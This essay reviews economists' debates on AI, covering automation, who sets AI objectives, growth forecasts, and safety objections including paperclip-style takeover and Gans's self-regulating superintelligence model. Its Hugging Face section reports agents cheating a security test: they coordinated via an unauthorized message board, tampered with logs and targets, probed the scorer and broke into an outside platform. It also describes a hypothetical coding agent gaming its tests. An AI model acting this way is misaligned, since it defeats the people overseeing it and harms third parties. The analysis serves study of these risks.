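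That criticism led the authors to study how whole systems change, the theme of *Power and Prediction*. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came when they redesigned the factory around electricity. Giving a hospital's doctors a diagnostic tool is like swapping the engine, while hiring different people and moving diagnosis out of the consulting room is like redesigning the factory. The authors are therefore close to Acemoglu on timing, since redesign takes years. Who benefits remains an open question, because an employer can also redesign an organization to need fewer people.

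*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) changes the model of a job so that the qualities of its tasks multiply, and one bad step ruins the whole. The economist Michael Kremer used the name "O-ring" for this kind of production in 1993, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose output is the product of the quality of two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours a worker spends on it. A worker who splits one hour equally produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first task at a quality of 0.6, the worker can spend the full hour on the second, and output rises to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. To do the second task better than the worker, a machine must now beat a quality of 1.0, up from 0.5. Automating the first task raises output if the machine's quality is above 0.25, even if it is below the worker's original 0.5.

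Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so nobody can assess tasks one by one. They also conclude that firms may adopt several tools at once even though the technology improves gradually, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also derives sudden jumps in automation, but there they arise because neighboring steps in a workflow are worth automating together.

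However, the machine has to beat 1.0 only if the firm cares about quality alone. A firm also saves the worker's wage by automating everything. If the same machine can do both tasks and costs nothing to run, the worker is worth the following to the firm.

| Machine quality on each task | Output with the worker on one task | Output with no worker | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
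| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

As the machine improves, the job becomes more productive, but the maximum the firm would pay to keep the worker falls. Gans acknowledges that once the firm can credibly automate the whole job, the worker may contribute more, but the firm also has a better alternative to the worker. If the machine cannot do the second task at all, this problem disappears, and the worker contributes more as the machine gets better at the first.

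The argument also fails if demand grows too little. In the example, output per worker rises from 0.25 to 0.6, so a firm that used to need 100 workers now needs 42 to make the same amount. It will keep all 100 only if its sales rise to 2.4 times their previous level. Imas makes this condition central in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* and adds that jobs with few tasks are the most exposed. A firm that automates one of a job's twenty tasks must still pay the worker, and it saves the whole wage only when it automates the last one. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants.

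Benzell argued in the interview that extra time does not always improve work. A doctor with a poor bedside manner may be no better with twice as long for each patient. If the worker in the example stays at 0.5 on the second task, output rises only to 0.3, and a machine again has to beat just 0.5. Goldfarb answered that over time other people would take the job, which is a reasonable reply about medicine but does not help the doctor who is replaced. He also said that economists lack good data on how strongly tasks within jobs complement each other. The O-ring argument shows that counting exposed tasks can overstate job losses, but nobody yet knows how often it does.

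### Who chooses the objective

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, shares Acemoglu's concern with power but describes AI differently. In *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (2022), he contrasts Acemoglu's treatment of AI as a production technology with his own treatment of it as automated decision-making, in which a system uses data to maximize some reward. The political questions are then who defines the reward, who owns the data and who runs the optimization.

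In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), Kasy argues that the basic conflict over AI is among people with different interests, and that those who control the data, computers, expertise and energy have the most say in it. From its owner's point of view, a social media algorithm that maximizes engagement works correctly even if it harms teenagers. Giving people rights over their own data would not solve the problem, because a model learns patterns from many people, and one person's refusal to share data barely affects what it can predict, even about that person. Kasy concludes that control has to be collective, and his proposals include assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. He adds that reformers will need some leverage over AI companies' profits, because the companies pursue profit.

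Acemoglu's objection adds the question of whose valuation should count, which the authors' definition of judgment leaves open. In the fraud example, an honest customer whom the bank refuses may be stranded at a petrol station, and that harm matters to the bank only if the customer leaves. The bank's prediction can be accurate and its judgment sound, in the authors' sense, while the customer is worse off.

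Gans has partly accepted this point. In October 2026 Acemoglu posted seven questions about AI on Twitter, which Gans (2026) collected with his replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. In his reply to the first, about "distorted intelligence", Gans also took up Acemoglu's earlier question of whose objectives AI serves. He recalled that *Prediction Machines* had said a human always chooses the objective function, which formally states what a system should maximize. Like Goldfarb, he accepted that AI companies' staff impose their choices on everyone who uses the systems, and he added that users sometimes do not notice. He wrote that Acemoglu "has a point" here, and cited the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic had written a constitution for its AI without any public convention.

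Acemoglu's second question was how a democratic society can leave the direction of AI to experts if AI will transform jobs, politics and daily life. He gave four opposing arguments: politics is too polarized, the subject is too complex for most citizens, competition between companies and between the United States and China will keep development on a good course, and the industry's leaders are ethical enough to trust. He found much of this unconvincing, and replied to the first argument that large decisions sometimes bring a divided society together.

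Kasy answers the argument from complexity by saying that citizens can judge what a model maximizes, which data it uses and which decisions it makes without understanding how it works. This is persuasive for a system that ranks job applicants or sets bail. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because developers shape its behavior by training it on many examples and users give it a different aim every time.

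## The objection that the view leaves out transformation and catastrophe

Acemoglu and Kasy ask who chooses an AI system's objective. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent severe harm from AI, doubt that the people who choose the objective can make a very capable system pursue it. Many also expect AI that could do almost all human work, which would change the economy far more than a fall in the price of one input.

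### Horses and superintelligence

McCluskey, who expected machines to take over most judgment eventually, raised both concerns in his 2019 review of *Prediction Machines*. He agreed with the book that current trends implied at most a short-term rise in unemployment. But the book mentions that horses lost their work a century ago, and he thought it dismissed the comparison with human workers without a clear reason. Once AI exceeds human cognitive abilities, he wrote, wages might no longer cover a person's food.

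Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. That may keep them employed, but their wages could still be too low to live on. Suppose machines are plentiful, cost 1 dollar an hour, and do in an hour what takes a person 100 hours. No employer will then pay a person more than 1 cent an hour for the task. A rise in the value of judgment doesn't help workers if machines also supply the judgment.

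McCluskey also complained that the authors' dismissal of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggested they didn't quite understand it. He did not say which claim they had misread. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI with the harmless goal of making paperclips. More resources mean more paperclips, so a sufficiently capable system would take resources from people and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Gans, one of the authors, knew this argument well, because he had written a formal paper about it the year before their own book came out.

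In *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that economists learn to classify AI as capital, like an injection-molding machine, and so stop asking what motives it will have and who will hold power. He also argues that economics courses teach that trade is better than isolation, but that a strong enough party may do better still by killing others and taking their property. Byrnes addresses economists in general, and he criticizes Tyler Cowen and Acemoglu by name but does not mention Agrawal, Gans or Goldfarb. One reader replied that economists leave out AI coups because they don't expect AI to be capable of them, not because they confuse it with machinery.

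### Gans's self-restraining superintelligence

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts Bostrom's premises and looks for a reason the disaster might still not happen. The paper uses a model of a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that is stronger than every person and can always use more resources takes everything. The AI starts with no strength and has to invest in it. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it requires, the AI keeps investing until it is the strongest party.

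Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in power. The paperclip AI would have the same problem with this specialist that people have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and would spend everything on gaining more power, leaving nothing for paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on. It could still use research AIs, which have no power to take anything. It would get its resources only by voluntary trade, and its existence would leave nobody worse off.

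Gans called the argument preliminary in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), a post on the blog Digitopoly. In the paper, he acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself as a single system while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open whether this is possible. His 2018 working paper was published in *AI & Society* in 2026.

In a discussion of *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans's column on the paper, on the online forum LessWrong, one reader argued that an AI's goal already exists as code, so the AI could copy it into a successor far more easily than people can write down human values. Another replied that an AI can have code without having its goal in a separate, reusable module. This reply applies well to current AI models, whose developers cannot point to the part that contains a goal.

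The first reader also argued that the AI would take the gamble of building a more powerful successor. Suppose it can make a million paperclips safely, or a million billion if it builds a successor that turns out to share its goal. An AI that cares only about the expected number will build the successor if the chance of success is above one in a billion. The AI in Gans's model doesn't take this gamble because the model assumes the successor is certain to hand nothing back. If there were even a slight chance that it would, the AI would build it.

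### Choosing an objective and getting it

In October 2026, Gans argued that a human always chooses the objective function. In machine learning, people choose the loss function, which measures the errors that training reduces, and this choice expresses their preferences. People also design the guardrails and rate the system's answers during training. Gans contrasted this with the computers of science fiction that have minds of their own, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

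Goldfarb's claim that machines will always need human judgment depends on a related premise. When he introduced the claim in the Justified Posteriors interview, he asked the hosts to assume that the machines' "goals are to help humans". The AI safety argument is about whether developers can build machines with such goals.

Gans himself wrote in 2017 that people face a control problem because they cannot describe their utility function and program it into an AI as its reward.

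A well-chosen objective may also fail to become the system's aim. Training adjusts a system until it scores well on the training cases, and systems with different aims can get the same score. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. One agent learns to write correct programs, while another learns to make the tests report a pass by any available means. As long as writing a correct program is the only way to pass, both agents get full marks, and the developer cannot tell them apart by score. They behave differently only once they can edit the tests.

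A human chose the same objective for both agents. Gans's statement is therefore true of training, but we cannot infer from it what the trained system will do. Goldfarb's conclusion also depends on its premise, because a machine with other aims might still study what people want but could use the knowledge to manipulate them.

### Superintelligence or distorted intelligence

In his exchange with Gans, Acemoglu first asked, "Is the problem superintelligence or distorted intelligence?" He thought the debate wrongly equated intelligence with autonomous, goal-driven behavior, which plants and insects also show. In his view, intelligence is general and holistic, and usually well adapted to its environment. Current models have impressive capabilities, but in pursuing those capabilities AI companies may be creating something distorted. He added that the answer to his question affects which dangers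 to watch for, which regulations to adopt and how much to hope for.

Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, attributes cheating, overconfidence and flattery in AI models to reinforcement learning on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and benchmark scores. Companies also retrain the whole model for each new task, which may disturb its other abilities unpredictably. Acemoglu compares these models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

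Gans replied that Acemoglu was describing Bostrom's paperclip problem, and that these systems are "super AND distorted". He objected to confinement because it would discourage experiments and leave the remaining ones to a few organizations. He argued that if governments and companies had taken this approach earlier, most people would not be using AI and start-ups would have had no chance. He acknowledged a bias, because very risk-averse regulators would surely have forbidden a start-up he is connected with. He accepted that the risks are real but was optimistic about dealing with problems after they arise, since people have learned to live with other people "with all their distortions".

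### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 is relevant to both positions. Agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated it, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt summarized the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

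In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program and obtain a hidden code called a flag. One agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on an internal server. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, used the board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the flag in any task.

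They kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail any agent that had obviously cheated. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones and alter the logs. They also recruited "sacrificial" agents, which ended their own runs to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it.

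Acemoglu's account of narrow metrics fits this motive well. His description of current models as a "brittle house of cards" fits less well, because the agents kept up a coordinated research effort for days. Gans's phrase "super and distorted" fits better. But the incident also shows that humans can choose the objective without controlling how agents interpret or pursue it. Although people at OpenAI chose the test, nobody there decided on the break-in, and the agents were trying to satisfy a scoring rule that OpenAI was not applying.

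The incident also casts doubt on an assumption that the model in Gans's 2017 paper depends on. The model assumes that nobody can form a coalition to gain power, but hundreds of these agents joined forces within days. This does not refute the model, because the agents were not seeking power for its own sake.

The agents in this case were already in sandboxes, and confinement did not work. Acemoglu's proposal is different, and the incident does not test it, because a model trained only for legal work might not know how to break out of a sandbox.

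### Learning after the fact

Gans's approach requires people to notice harm, understand it and correct it. OpenAI responded to the break-in by withdrawing the main model involved and letting in outside investigators. But by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of the report, states that three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned repairs from the investigation.

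Commenters on LessWrong also pointed out that the investigators could not query the main model and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, one of which had taken part in the attack. In one case, the AI reviewer did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. People therefore learned slowly and incompletely from this incident, even though the harm was recoverable.

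People cannot learn from irreversible harm in time to prevent it. If each release of a new system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that ends human control, the chance of getting through 100 releases without one is about 37 percent. Learning from accidents can reduce such a risk only if smaller ones come first and resemble the catastrophe closely enough to teach people how to prevent it. The Hugging Face break-in may be such an accident, but nobody can be sure that one will precede every catastrophe.

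Gans's comparison with people has the same weakness. Societies can manage difficult people because no individual is stronger than everyone else combined. In Gans's 2017 model, an AI that is stronger than everyone takes everything, and nobody can correct the mistake later. The 2017 paper also states that only removing a powerful agent's agency can prevent it from doing harm, which is closer to Acemoglu's position than to Gans's 2026 reply.

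His point about the drawbacks of confinement still holds for most uses of AI. A faulty AI teaching assistant can annoy a class for a week before someone fixes it. It makes sense to let people experiment with such products while restricting agents that can break into computer systems.

### How fast the economy could grow

In the Justified Posteriors interview, the hosts asked Goldfarb the forecasting questions from a recent survey of other economists. The survey described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI can complete half of eight-hour coding tasks. In the moderate one, it handles five-day coding tasks and runs partly autonomous laboratories. In the rapid one, it outperforms the best people at research, coding and leadership and does nearly all physical tasks.

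| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Annual GDP growth by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.5% |
| Goldfarb | 5 to 10% | the rest, about equally divided | the rest, about equally divided | 2 to 3% |

Goldfarb at first gave the slow scenario no chance, then corrected himself. METR's 27-hour time horizon already puts public models past the slow scenario in coding. Yet Goldfarb's growth forecast is close to that of the more cautious economists. When Benzell suggested that even the rapid scenario would hardly bring growth above 3 percent, Goldfarb agreed, because he expects many bottlenecks. When asked which would be the biggest, he said "we'll find out". He also warned against subtracting today's growth of about 2 percent from future growth to find AI's contribution, since growth might have fallen to zero without new inventions.

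An example with invented numbers shows how bottlenecks limit growth. Suppose a unit of output takes 100 hours of work, and machines take over 30 of them at no cost. The same workforce can then produce 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much. Spread over the 24 years to 2050, that adds 1.5 percent a year. If machines take over 60 hours, output can rise to 2.5 times its original level, which adds 3.9 percent a year. The remaining human work limits the total gain in both cases, but growth in the second would exceed Goldfarb's forecast. The forecast therefore holds only if machines cannot do a large share of the work or firms adopt them slowly.

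If machines do all 100 hours, including the work of building more machines, human work no longer limits growth. A stock of machines that doubles every two years would allow growth of about 41 percent a year. Byrnes expects something like this. Economists believe that more workers do not make labor less valuable in the long run, because there is always more to do, and that products get cheaper as firms gain experience in making them. AI that could do everything ambitious people do would have both properties, so making more of it would remain worthwhile. As a precedent for a factory that copies itself, Byrnes cites the cyanobacterium, which can double in a day.

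An economics professor who commented on the post agreed that dividing the economy into labor and capital misleads economists, and proposed dividing it into physical work and information processing instead. In this division, AI and human thought are both information processing, so an economy that can copy AI can expand a resource that used to grow only with the population. Another reader objected that chips and electricity would run short. Byrnes replied that people or machines would soon design around most shortages. Neither had evidence of how long that would take, and the growth rate depends heavily on it. Acemoglu also sees uncertainty here, and told Fortune that really large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

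Byrnes and Goldfarb agree that GDP is a poor measure of such a change. If robots made medicine very cheap, Goldfarb said, medicine would become a smaller part of GDP, as agriculture did. A cure for cancer could benefit people enormously but add little to measured growth. His 2 to 3 percent is therefore compatible with large changes in how people live, and it does not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

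### The authors on transformative AI

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since written about much more powerful systems. Their paper *Genius on Demand* (2025) models what happens when AI supplies an unlimited number of "geniuses". In the model, questions lie along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, so their work loses value as questions get further from it and becomes worthless at distance q. Geniuses work out each answer afresh, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. A manager assigns each question to whoever adds the most value.

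The numbers in the following table are not from the paper. The table sets q at 0.4 and the cost coefficient at 2 for human geniuses and 3 for AI geniuses. The last column shows an AI with a coefficient of 1.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius | More efficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
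| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At first, managers keep their routine workers and move the scarce human geniuses to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Later they reorganize, and AI replaces routine workers completely if its cost coefficient is at most 1/q², which is 6.25 here. This forecast is much bleaker for ordinary knowledge workers than the one in *Prediction Machines*.

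Human geniuses keep the hardest questions only because the paper assumes that AI is never more efficient than they are. In the last column, AI is better at every distance, and its lead is largest on the hardest questions. The model also addresses part of Byrnes's criticism by treating AI as a worker in its own right. But the AI has no aims of its own, and the manager always decides what it works on, so misalignment cannot arise in the model.

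In an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, Agrawal and Gans advise firms to test AI's proposals with pilots and audits before relying on them, because a proposal may be "persuasive on paper but fail in production". They also favor regulatory sandboxes, according to Project Liberty's announcement of *The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2*. Sandboxes let firms try new products under supervision, which limits the damage the experiments can do.

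*Genius on Demand* is also a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), which Agrawal edited with Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The editors asked contributors to assume that AI will match or exceed the best human minds in almost every field. In the introduction, the editors describe a shift from "specialized prediction machines to potentially general-purpose cognitive systems", which departs from the premise Gans still held in 2025.

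Several chapters address what the critics found missing. Benjamin Jones supports Goldfarb's view of growth by arguing that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit what even unlimited intelligence could achieve. Restrepo's chapter is closer to McCluskey's fear about horses. He finds that wages may converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and that labor's share of income approaches zero even if people still have some work. Whether people could live on those wages would depend on the prices of computing and food.

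Chad Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. He starts from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. For example, someone who would pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk would, at the same rate, pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk. That is more than annual US GDP per person. The right budget also depends on how much spending can lower the risk. Jones estimates that it probably exceeds 1 percent of GDP a year, with a baseline of about 16 percent. The money would go to preventing a catastrophe, whereas Gans would rather manage AI's risks after the fact.
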